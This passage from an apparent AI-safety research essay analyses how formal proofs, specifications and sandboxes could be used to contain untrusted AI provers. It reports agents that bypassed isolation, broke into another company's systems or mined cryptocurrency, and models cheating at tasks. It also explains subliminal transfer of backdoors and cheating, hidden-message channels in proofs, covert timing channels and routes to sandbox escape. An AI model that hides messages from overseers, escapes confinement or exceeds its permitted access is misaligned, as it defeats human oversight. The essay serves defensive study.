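A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin helps. Suppose both models start with the same internal settings θ, and training gives the teacher its preference by moving it a small distance to θ + Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the settings. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is a positive step size. The component of this move in the teacher's direction has the sign of

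Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

So whatever x is about, the student either moves towards the teacher or makes no progress in that direction. The calculation does not apply if the student starts from different settings.

Later work found that a shared origin is very helpful but not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia language models. They compared each student with a control trained on numbers from a model with no added preference, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

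| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial settings, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial settings | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A different origin therefore weakens the effect but does not rule it out. One student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. But Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

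The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% when they tested it without the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on, which is commonly used to save computing power. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training a whole model, though a much smaller one.

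A liking for wolves is harmless, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies can't tell whether the student prefers the animal or has only become more likely to mention it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried to transfer more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count the letters in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday requests. Training a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

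They also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student trained on number sequences without names or French, but then answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. They also steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task it could win only by hacking the game. Its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, which a proof file doesn't contain, whereas the letter-counting student learned from text alone.

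Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning with formal proofs. The experiments described here used numbers, lists of words and ordinary prose. Proofs might carry less of the signal, because the checker rejects most strings of symbols, while almost any list of numbers is acceptable. But a long proof contains many free choices, and a prover that learns from its own accepted proofs, as STP does, by design comes from the same base model as its teacher.

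If the effect does occur with proofs, it matters most for provers that cheat. Developers who discover that a prover exploits its checker will probably discard the fake proofs and train the next version on the valid ones. The chess experiment suggests that discarding the fake proofs might not be enough, since the valid ones would also come from a model inclined to cheat. Restricting the prover's world knowledge would not help, because a prover can learn to cheat without any. It would be safer to start the next version from a separately initialised model and train it on proofs from another source.

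### Checking the proof and deleting it

The surest way to keep hidden messages from reaching a human reader or another copy of the prover is never to deliver the proof. If a safeguard turns N distinguishable proofs into M distinguishable results, the most the prover can communicate through them falls from log₂ N bits to log₂ M. Deleting the proof makes M equal to 1, so the proof conveys zero bits. As with Alice's oracle, a sealed machine checks the proof and releases only the verdict, so only the verdict and its timing can carry a signal.

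Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes a much stronger way to contain an AI. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without the key that would reveal what the program is doing. Operators encrypt the AI and run it on a machine without the key, so its output is encrypted too. They then destroy the AI, check the output while it is still encrypted, and decrypt only the one-bit verdict. Christiano argues that the AI can't affect the outside world in any way a computer could detect. If it could, someone could use that effect to distinguish an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

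The encryption methods available when Christiano wrote were very slow and relied on new mathematical assumptions. He also accepted that radiation from the decrypting machine might leak the key. He originally planned to have the boxed AI design a "certifiably friendly" successor, and he thought the friendliness test was weaker than the box. One commenter worried that dozens of people would have to read the AI's proof of its successor's friendliness, which would give the AI many chances to manipulate them. Another replied that a computer can check any formal proof. When people have already written down the theorem, the test is an ordinary proof checker.

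The encrypted box protects people while the AI is running, but it can't make a decrypted proof harmless. Christiano acknowledges that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give them. If people decrypt only the verdict on the proof, an ordinary sealed machine would hide the proof equally well, so the encryption helps only against what the AI does during its search.

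### Proof irrelevance

Lean's logic already treats the choice of proof as unimportant. In Lean a proposition is a type, and each of its proofs is an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". Different numbers are different objects, but Lean has a rule called proof irrelevance for propositions. If p and q both prove P, then

p = q.

No later theorem can depend on whether the library's proof that there is a prime above 100 uses 101 or 103. People can therefore replace a prover's proof with any other valid proof of the same theorem, or hide it, without invalidating anything built on it. Lean also leaves proofs out of the programs it compiles, so a message in a program's correctness proof never reaches the running program.

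The two proofs are interchangeable only within the logic, though, and anyone who opens the file can see whether it uses 101 or 103. The rule also doesn't apply to programs. A program that returns 101 and one that returns 103 are different objects, so people who ask for a program that finds such a prime still get whichever prime the prover chose.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of theorems

Sometimes the owner of a proof wants to convince people without showing it to them. A zero-knowledge proof certifies that a valid proof exists and reveals nothing else about it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, credit a Stanford project called zkPi with showing that this can work for Lean, though only for part of Lean's logic. Their own system, macroLean, handles all of it. It runs nanoda, the second Lean kernel mentioned earlier, inside software that certifies its own execution.

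The certificate for each of three elementary theorems was about 4 kilobytes long and took 15 to 19 minutes to make. Lean checks one of these theorems, n + 0 = 0 + n, in about two thousandths of a second. A recipient can verify each certificate in under a third of a second.

Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to keep the prover's secrets from the reader, not to stop the prover from sending the reader a message. If an untrusted prover makes the certificate, it can choose the random numbers that go into it. Anderson notes that a sender can hide messages in the random numbers used for digital signatures, and certificates may have the same weakness. The macroLean certificate also comes with a public 256-bit fingerprint of the file it checked, and the fingerprint depends on which proof the prover chose.

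Trusted software should therefore make the certificate, but somebody who has the proof and a trusted machine can check the proof and then delete the proof without making a certificate. The certificate is worth making only when an outsider needs convincing. It also adds complicated software that has to be trusted. By exploiting bugs in similar software from Google, Trail of Bits certified that it knew an unusually fast quantum algorithm that it didn't have.

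### Stripping and rewriting proofs

People who want to keep a proof can start by removing its names and comments, which the checker doesn't need. Wang, Li and colleagues' other system, microLean, stores no variable names, only numbers that show which assumption each variable refers to. Removing names and comments deletes anything the prover wrote in English, including nearly every message that an unsuspecting person could read. The order of the lemmas, the method and any unnecessary steps remain.

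A more thorough approach is to rewrite the proof. Anderson recounts that American postal censors rephrased telegrams during the Second World War to destroy hidden messages. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Anderson gives two conditions under which a censor can block a hidden channel completely. The censor has to understand the messages at least as well as the people sending them, and the legitimate content has to be cleanly separable from the hidden content.

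The second condition often fails for letters, because their wording matters to the reader. It holds for a proof if people care only whether the theorem is true, since any other valid proof is just as useful to them. The checker can confirm that a rewritten proof is still valid. Software can sort independent lemmas alphabetically by their statements, which removes the 61 bits in the earlier example, and can delete steps that the proof never uses.

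The ideal would be to keep one standard version of all proofs that express the same idea, but this is hard even for simple theorems. One proof of A → (A → A) uses the first assumption, and another uses the second. Neither contains an unnecessary step, so a program that only deletes such steps leaves the prover free to choose between them. A proof by induction and a proof by algebra are even harder to reduce to a common form. Rewriting a proof without its lemmas would remove some of the prover's choices, but it can make the proof exponentially longer.

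Researchers are already developing ways to compress Lean proofs, as in *LeanPolish* (2026). But a shorter proof isn't necessarily a standard one. If another untrusted AI shortens the proof, it can add its own message.

People can further reduce the room for hidden messages by asking the prover only for a hint that names the library theorems the proof needs. A simple trusted program then searches for a proof that uses them. If the prover names 5 theorems out of 1,000, it can choose from about 8 × 10¹² hints, so its choice can carry about 43 bits of hidden information. A full proof of several pages can carry far more. This method works only when the hint makes the proof easy enough for the simple program to find.

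Rewriting is less certain to stop subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's answers with a random one, keeping only the frequencies of the numbers that began the answers. The new data still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in models from another family. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. If frequencies also matter in proofs, sorting the lemmas will not be enough, because it doesn't change how often the prover uses each one.

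*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a more precise remedy, which is to keep the student from learning from the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Most of the effect comes from those positions, and it mostly disappears when they are excluded. To find them, however, developers need to know which trait they are looking for.

### What people lose when they delete a proof

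Mathematicians often value a proof more for its ideas than for confirming that a theorem is true. If a sealed machine reported that the Riemann hypothesis is provable and then erased the proof, they would know that it was true but not why, and they would have no new method to use elsewhere. They also couldn't recheck the proof. When Lean's developers repaired the kernel in July 2026, people who had kept their proofs could run them again. Storing proofs where only checkers can read them easily avoids this second problem.

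People who want the AI's ideas have to read something. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one participant considered having the AI write a textbook. Several generations of researchers would each rewrite it for the next, in the hope that this would remove any manipulation in the original. Christiano replied that a textbook able to take control of its reader could also make the reader write an equally dangerous one. Another commenter doubted that any printed page, read at normal speed, could reliably take control of people.

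A formal proof without names or comments gives a prover much less opportunity to send hidden messages than a textbook does. A mathematician is unlikely to accidentally decode a threat hidden in the order of the lemmas. If she reads only the stripped proof, restricting what the prover knows about the world adds little protection, and stripping the proof takes far less work than training a restricted prover.

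Restricting what a prover knows about the world adds more protection when the reader is a capable AI, which might decode hidden messages that a person would miss. Whatever code the prover uses, it cannot pass on facts about the world that it never received.

Restriction also matters if people ask the prover to explain its proof in ordinary language, which would give an informed prover many ways to mislead them. A restricted prover can't write that explanation, so a person or another AI has to. If a general language model writes it, that model could mislead readers to serve its own aims.

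## Influence through proposed specifications and theorems

Premise 2 of the redundancy argument is that the theorem states what people need. The grid example relied on this, but the premise becomes doubtful when an AI helps decide what to prove. That is why Bob was alarmed when Alice suggested letting her oracle propose theorems. The checker can't determine whether a statement is the one people had in mind.

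### Lemmas, definitions and specifications

Some proposals are harmless. Suppose people have fixed a theorem T, and the prover proposes a lemma L as a step towards it. The checker accepts T only if it receives valid proofs of L and of the claim that L implies T, so an accepted T is true however odd L looks. A false lemma has no proof, and a pointless one only wastes time. People can therefore let a hostile prover propose any number of lemmas, along with any definitions that appear only inside the proof.

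A definition that appears in T is different, because it can change what T means, as redefining "prime" would. The change can also be accidental. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, gives an example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. The definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every whole number i. But in this polynomial the coefficients of x³ and all higher powers are 0, which is even. No polynomial meets the definition, so any claim that every such polynomial has some property has a valid proof, whatever the property is. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs.

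In Lean, 1/2 × 2 equals 1 if the numbers are fractions but 0 if they are whole numbers, because Lean rounds whole-number division down. A solver that may choose the kind of number can therefore prove either answer. The collection's maintainers now specify the kind of number before anyone attempts the problem.

An AI that proposes the specification has the most influence of all, because it decides what counts as success.

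### Specifications that are proved and worthless

Suppose people want a program f that sorts a list x, and an AI proposes this specification:

for every x, f(x) is in order,

where a list y is in order if yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j. A program that always returns the empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and the checker is right to accept it. The missing requirement, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, is that the output contain the same items as the input:

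for every x, f(x) is in order and f(x) is a rearrangement of x.

Other specifications fail because of what they assume. Many have the form

for every x, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)),

where the precondition P describes the inputs the program may expect and the postcondition Q describes what it must then do. If no x satisfies P, every program meets the specification, whatever Q is. Suppose the specification for a ventilator assumes that the air pressure reading is between 900 and 1,100, because one engineer was thinking in hectopascals, and also that it is below 120, because another was thinking in kilopascals. Each assumption looks sensible, but no reading satisfies both. A program that does nothing would then pass, even if Q were "no patient ever comes to harm".

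People can catch a precondition that no input satisfies by demanding an example of one that does. But one example doesn't show that the precondition covers the situations that will arise. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small Java program that swaps capital and lowercase letters and leaves other characters alone. A language model's specification for the program passed verification, but the precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+". The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have passed.

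### Who should write the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro leave writing the specification to people, with an AI helping to check that nothing desirable is missing. They think some specifications are easy to write, such as one stating that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But they also mention that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system that admitted only people who entered that code would have met their specification, even though the code was easy to guess.

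Critics in an online discussion of the paper asked where a trustworthy assistant would come from. One of them used the example of a rule that nobody can fly a plane into a building. One AI turns the rule into a formal specification, another writes the flight software with a proof, and a simple program checks the proof. This check means the AI that writes the software doesn't have to be safe, but the one that writes the specification still does, so the original problem remains. The specification might also be as unreadable as a neural network.

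Another critic doubted that anyone could write such specifications. To state formally that an AI recognises dogs, we would need a mathematical function that takes the colours of about a million pixels and gives the probability that a person would see a dog. The best function anyone has is one that a neural network has learned from photographs. A proof that used it as the specification would only show that the AI's outputs match those of a network nobody understands.

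Omohundro replied that people can check an untrusted AI's proofs. He thought coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that many such rules are simple and reusable. For example, programs should not read memory outside their bounds or reveal private information, and vehicles should not crash into things. The first rules for dangerous equipment could be digital versions of the ones people already follow in biohazard laboratories. He agreed that choosing the rules is far from trivial and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade. A critic answered that his approach would let people avoid trusting an AI once they had a specification, but that they would need the AI to write it.

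Omohundro's reply works well for rules like memory safety. One specification serves millions of programs, so many experts can examine it over many years, and nobody has to rely on an AI's draft. The reply works less well for the rule against crashing into things. That specification has to define "things" to include a child and exclude a drifting plastic bag, using only the colours and distances that a car's sensors measure.

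ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, takes a similar view of where the danger lies. In May 2026 it published a new thesis for its programme on AI and formal verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, writes that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds ways to help people audit specifications, for instance by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions, and to draw out requirements that people know but have never written down. Some of these requirements are political, such as how much risk is acceptable when the people affected disagree.

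Ammann assumes that AI can greatly speed up this work without anyone having to trust it blindly. But the thesis lists as an open question how much help people can get from an AI that isn't aligned and reliable, which is close to what the critics had asked.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Much of the evidence comes from autoformalisation, in which a machine translates ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared human and automated verdicts on two AI translators, Herald and Kimina, which turned competition problems into Lean. In one comparison, Herald's own automated judge approved 97.5% of its translations and people approved 62.7%, so people rejected more than a third of the translations that the judge approved. The figures for Kimina were 98.4% and 90.6%, though human approval was only 75.4% in another comparison.

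Small mistakes can change a statement's meaning. Two Lean experts who examined 100 AI-written statements for *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) found some that kept only one direction of an original "if and only if". *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that left out a side condition at the end of a long textbook definition, an omission the early checks missed. Later agents that inherited such wrong statements tended to work around them instead of repairing them. A large body of valid proofs can therefore rest on a wrong definition until a person traces the problem to its source.

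AI-written specifications for programs have similar faults. Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that had passed verification. Six language models wrote nearly all of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the program's result. Only 35.6% both held on most correct runs of the program and ruled out most wrong outputs. In another 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the program itself.

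These figures depend heavily on how the task is set. With one family of instructions, 2.6% of the verified specifications lacked a postcondition, and with another, 35.7% did. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, were also old by 2026.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, ran a more revealing test on newer models. They took 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They showed GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each program with the contest's problem description and asked for a specification, without saying whether the program was faulty. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification.

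Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers judged faithfulness by running test cases and couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications. They had also turned off the models' extended reasoning. Most of the other attempts failed harmlessly, with invalid syntax or a specification that rejected the program for the wrong reason.

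The dangerous outcome, a faulty program that passed verification, occurred in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 74 of these, the specification was too weak to expose the fault. In the other 111, the model had written the program's wrong behaviour into the specification, so the proof showed only that the program matched a faulty specification.

The same experiment shows how this can happen without any bad intent. When the programs were correct, the three models got 341 of 1,500 specifications verified when they saw only the code and 277 when they also saw the problem description. One program counted the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it also saw the description, it defined the figure layer by layer, as the problem did, and the verifier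 couldn't prove that this definition agreed with the formula. The second specification was arguably better, because it didn't assume that the formula was right. If developers reward an AI for writing specifications that pass verification, they encourage it to restate what the program already does.

None of these experiments involved an AI trying to deceive anyone. They show how often a flawed specification gets past a verifier by accident, which is a reason to expect that a capable AI could get one past it on purpose.

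### Proofs of mis-stated open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of premise 2, because people state them carefully and nobody knows the answers in advance. Even so, *Formal Conjectures* reports correcting 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. Translation introduced 252 of these errors, and the other 39 came from the original texts, which left a convention unstated or were wrong. An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of those had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

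AI provers have found several of the errors by solving a problem that differed from the intended one. Problem 918 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions concerns the number of colours needed to colour an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. A draft translation required certain parts of the network to need exactly a countable infinity of colours, whereas Erdős's earlier version allowed that many or fewer. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped to expose the ambiguity.

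Number 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by a certain margin. Its source misstated the problem by leaving out an upper limit on a + b. Without that limit, we can choose a = n and make b as large as we like. Both expressions then equal n! × b!, so the first divides the second.

The outcome was better for number 124. Its formal statement included an extra assumption by mistake, but the proof that Boris Alexeev obtained from an AI system called Aristotle didn't use it. People can test whether a proof uses an assumption by deleting the assumption and running the checker again.

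A prover can produce such results without a hostile motive. Suppose 2% of a collection's statements are accidentally easy because they are misstated, and a prover solves all of those but only 1% of the rest. Then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about two-thirds, of its successes are on misstated problems. This fits the experience of the maintainers, who mostly find errors in the statements when they inspect AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs. Restricting what a prover knows about the world wouldn't change this, since the errors are in the mathematics.

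### Separating the author from the prover

A restricted prover can't write a good specification for anything outside mathematics. For example, a prover that knows nothing about drugs can't know which dose an infusion pump must never exceed. People could tell it, but a complete specification would also require telling it about patients, nurses and power cuts, and then it would no longer be restricted. The natural arrangement is therefore for people or an informed AI to write the specification, and for a restricted prover only to prove that programs meet it.

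Mathematicians already use the first half of this split. *Formal Conjectures* contains statements that people have examined in advance, so others can use them as fixed targets. OpenAI's formal proof of its announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used the collection's statement with changes only to notation and similar details. Readers therefore didn't have to wonder whether OpenAI had chosen a convenient version of the problem.

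Fixing the statement first also weakens the case for restricting what the prover knows. If people settle the specification and its definitions before the prover sees them, and a tool like Comparator confirms that they haven't changed, the prover can't rewrite them, however much it knows. It can then influence what people specify only by selectively declining to prove some versions. For this channel, controlling who may edit the specification would prevent most of the influence that an expensive restriction on training would prevent.

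Even with this split, an informed AI still writes the specification. In the grid example, it could add a clause requiring districts with steady demand at night to lose power first, and justify it as a way to keep the load predictable. A restricted prover would then write a controller that cuts off the hospitals and prove it correct, without knowing that it cuts off hospitals. The prover's ignorance might even make things worse, since an honest prover that knew about hospitals could have warned people about the clause.

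Restricting what the prover knows does help when the author and the prover might work together, for instance if they are copies of the same model. An informed author could leave out the rule that protects hospitals, and an informed prover could recognise and exploit the gap, whereas a restricted prover would exploit it only by chance.

If the prover is restricted, an author who wants to cause a particular disaster usually has to write it into the specification. This helps reviewers, because a strange clause is easier to notice than a missing one. The protection isn't complete, because the author might arrange for the harmful controller to be the easiest to prove correct. The agents that Breen and colleagues studied could already choose slow programs because those programs were easy to verify.

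### Checking a specification

Human review is the most important check, since only people can decide what they want. A specification is often far easier to read than the program, as with the two clauses for sorting. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, but errors remain. Reviewers find it especially hard to notice omissions. If an AI wrote the draft, it may also have fitted the draft to their judgement, a danger Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Reviewers can reduce both problems by writing down what they want before they read the AI's version.

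A second check is to prove simple facts that should follow if the definitions are right. More than 2,100 of the collection's statements exist only for this purpose. For example, a contributor could test the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients by trying to prove that 3x² + x + 5 is one of them. The attempt would fail and expose the faulty definition.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* describes a systematic version of this for 164 programming tasks. A language model tries to prove that the specification accepts an input paired with its correct output. It also tries to prove this for wrong outputs, which the researchers produced by running deliberately damaged programs. If it succeeds with a wrong output, the specification is too loose.

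The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 tasks (28%). But when the researchers tested expert-written and reviewed specifications on only the correct outputs, just 50 (30%) passed, because the model often couldn't find the proofs. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* therefore treats a failed proof as inconclusive. Of the six models' specifications that accepted every correct output, none provably accepted a wrong one. Seriously loose specifications may therefore be rarer on short, simple tasks than Misu and colleagues' figures suggest.

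Test cases are much better at catching accidents than sabotage. Suppose a specification is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, and people test n inputs at random and notice any error. The chance that they miss the flaw is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 tests, a flaw that affects 1% of inputs has about 1 chance in 23,000 of going unnoticed. A flaw that affects one input in a million goes unnoticed about 99.9% of the time. An informed author can choose a rare input that matters greatly, such as a particular set of meter readings on a power grid.

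People can also have a prover search for counterexamples or for a suspiciously easy proof. For sorting, they might ask whether a program that ignores its input can meet the specification. A prover would quickly show that the faulty specification permits this and the corrected one doesn't. This method works best when a mistake makes a statement trivial or false. It might not have found the seven statements in the audit that had changed in meaning without becoming easier to prove.

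The most demanding check is to have two authors write specifications A and B separately and then ask for a proof that they are equivalent:

for every x and y, A(x, y) ⇔ B(x, y).

If there is a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, either both are correct or both contain the same mistake. If they differ, a single example can show it. The faulty sorting specification accepts the empty list as output for the input [2, 1], while the corrected one rejects it. People can then decide which version they meant, which is easier than searching one specification for something missing.

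Equivalence can be very hard to prove. The CLEVER benchmark requires an AI to prove that its specification matches a human one and to produce a verified program. The success rate was only 0.621%. The reference version may also be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found a textbook exercise about adding up part of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … whose official translation had the sum n/(n + 2) instead.

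Separate authors can also make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty text. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system for translating large bodies of mathematics, and lists errors in published definitions and theorems among the problems the system may have to pass to people. Two copies of one AI might share a blind spot, or leave out the same clause deliberately. It is therefore better to compare an AI's draft with a person's than with another draft from the same model.

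A restricted prover could do most of the formal work in these checks. It needs no knowledge of hospitals to find an empty precondition, a counterexample or a proof of equivalence, and people can verify whatever it finds. But it can't determine whether a counterexample matters. If it shows that the specification lets district 14 lose power for nine hours, somebody who knows what is in district 14 has to decide whether that is acceptable.

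## Side effects and withheld answers during the search for a proof

A proof checker checks only the finished proof, but premise 3 of the redundancy argument, that the prover affects the world only through accepted outputs, must hold for the minutes, hours or days that the prover runs on real machines. Suppose the utility in the grid example gives its prover a week to verify a controller. Checking the finished proof doesn't cover what happens because of the search. The prover uses processors, memory and perhaps a network during the week, and somebody may notice whether the proof arrives on Tuesday or Friday. If the week ends without a proof, the utility will build a different controller.

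### Confinement and covert channels

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, as a firm might run its accounts through a tax program. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing that data on, for instance to the program's owner. An operating system can stop the program from reading files it has no right to read, but the customer has given it this data.

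Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its use, which could hide a few bits. Covert channels are not intended for communication. For example, the program could alternate between computing and reading from disk, and another program on the same machine could detect the pattern in the machine's performance. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* defines timing channels, which are one type of covert channel, as those that convey information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

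Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can make such a signal reliable however small its effect on the machine, provided the effect isn't zero. Suppose a listener tries to read one binary signal every millisecond and gets it right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The capacity of this channel is

1 − H(0.51), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

That is about 0.00029 bits per signal, or 0.29 bits per second. Over a week, this comes to about 175,000 bits, enough for about 20,000 characters of text.

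Lampson wrote that a confined program must keep no memory from one run to the next. With that condition met, the simplest rule that works is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. He thought this impractical because ordinary software constantly needs the operating system. Isolation is much more practical for a prover, which needs only axioms, a theorem and a supply of computing steps. Lampson's alternative was masking, in which the customer decides in advance what the program may put into each legitimate or covert channel, and the operating system enforces the decision. He doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

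Lampson worried about stolen data, and a restricted prover has little to leak. But the channels that can leak data can also let the prover learn more than it was given. If it can sense how busy its machine is, for example, it can learn about that machine.

### What happens when Lean processes a proof

How much a prover can do before the check depends on the form it submits its work in. A Lean source file can define a new tactic and use it a few lines later, and Lean runs the tactic while processing the file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics and similar code "can perform arbitrary actions when run". Building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the user's machine, after which no further check is reliable. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

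An exported proof is much safer to process. It is a long expression in the kernel's small language, and the tactics have already run, so a checker can examine it without running any of the prover's code. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that nobody has to trust a tactic, however complicated, because it must produce a proof in that language. Exporting the proof is the only way to avoid trusting the parts of Lean outside the kernel.

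Getting the exported proof still requires processing the source file, which Comparator does in a sandbox. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, tells users not to compile the prover's file beforehand, because the file could alter the challenge file and make Comparator check a different theorem. Comparator uses an extra setting to guard against a vulnerability in the sandbox until a new version of Linux fixes it. The sandbox also lets the prover's code read the entire file system.

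The danger is greatest during the search, because a prover may submit many attempts at each theorem, such as the 128 that Vamshi and Yang allowed. If Lean processes every attempt, a harmful file does its harm before the checker rejects the proof. And if the prover gets Lean's error messages back, code in one attempt could put information about the machine into those messages for the prover to use in the next attempt. A prover could learn about computers this way even if its training data never mentioned them.

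The simplest remedy is to stop the prover from writing programs. Minimo, by Poesia and colleagues, and the prover by Ota and colleagues build proofs from a limited set of logical moves, and no sequence of those moves can open a file. A Lean prover could write exported proofs directly or choose from a fixed list of approved tactics. It couldn't write its own tactics, which can shorten long proofs, but its developers wouldn't have to remove anything it knows about the world. If it does need to write tactics, its operators can run each attempt on a machine with only Lean on it and no network connection, then erase the machine.

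### Agents that acted outside their tasks

Recent experience with isolating AI agents is discouraging. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a coding agent made unauthorised network connections during reinforcement learning and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs of such behaviour, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an outside analysis of how the agents collaborated.

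These were general agents with extensive knowledge of computers, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. The incidents therefore don't show what a prover trained only on mathematics would do.

But some of the causes could affect any prover. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of tools became more common during training, and that training then reinforced these attempts. The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

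Provers often work on statements that are false or too hard for them. If only an accepted proof earns a reward, a prover can earn it on a false statement only by cheating. Developers can reduce the pressure to cheat by rewarding a disproof as highly as a proof. They could also reward the prover for giving up on a hard problem, but then it would lose less by withholding a proof it had found.

### What a prover can learn about its own machine

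Training can teach a prover to exploit the machine it runs on even if the prover has no knowledge of machines, just as it can teach the "apply?" trick. Suppose an odd pattern in the output makes the software restart the timer, and the pattern appears by chance in one attempt in 10,000. It will appear about 100 times in a million attempts, and training will reinforce it whenever the extra time leads to a proof.

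An elaborate escape is much harder to learn this way. Suppose getting out of the sandbox takes four separate steps, each of which also appears by chance in one attempt in 10,000, and nothing is gained until all four are done. If the steps are independent, the chance that one attempt contains them all is

(10⁻⁴)⁴ = 10⁻¹⁶,

so a million attempts would almost certainly not be enough. A prover that has read about operating systems can try steps that make sense together and may need only a few attempts. Restriction therefore helps against elaborate escapes, unless the separate steps also earn rewards and training can teach them one at a time.

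Operators can also reduce what the prover can discover by giving it no network access, limiting its computing steps instead of its time, and starting every attempt from the same clean state. If the prover receives only a theorem and some random numbers and can return only an exported proof, it has almost no means of exploring its machine. Its computation still affects the power supply and produces heat and radio waves.

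Isolation doesn't strictly close this channel, because the software that enforces it may have flaws. Moon and Varshney note that the sandboxes and operating systems beneath their verified framework have been audited but not formally verified. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that had existed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. A prover that knows little about computers is less likely to exploit such flaws, so restricting that knowledge still adds protection.

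### What a verdict and its timing can convey

Suppose the isolation works and a sealed machine releases only a verdict on one fixed theorem. If the theorem is provable, the prover can choose only whether to deliver a proof or withhold it, so the verdict can carry at most one bit. If the theorem has no proof and the checker is sound, the verdict is always "not proved" and the prover can convey nothing through it.

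The prover has more freedom if it also controls when the verdict arrives or which theorem it proves.

| What the prover controls | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
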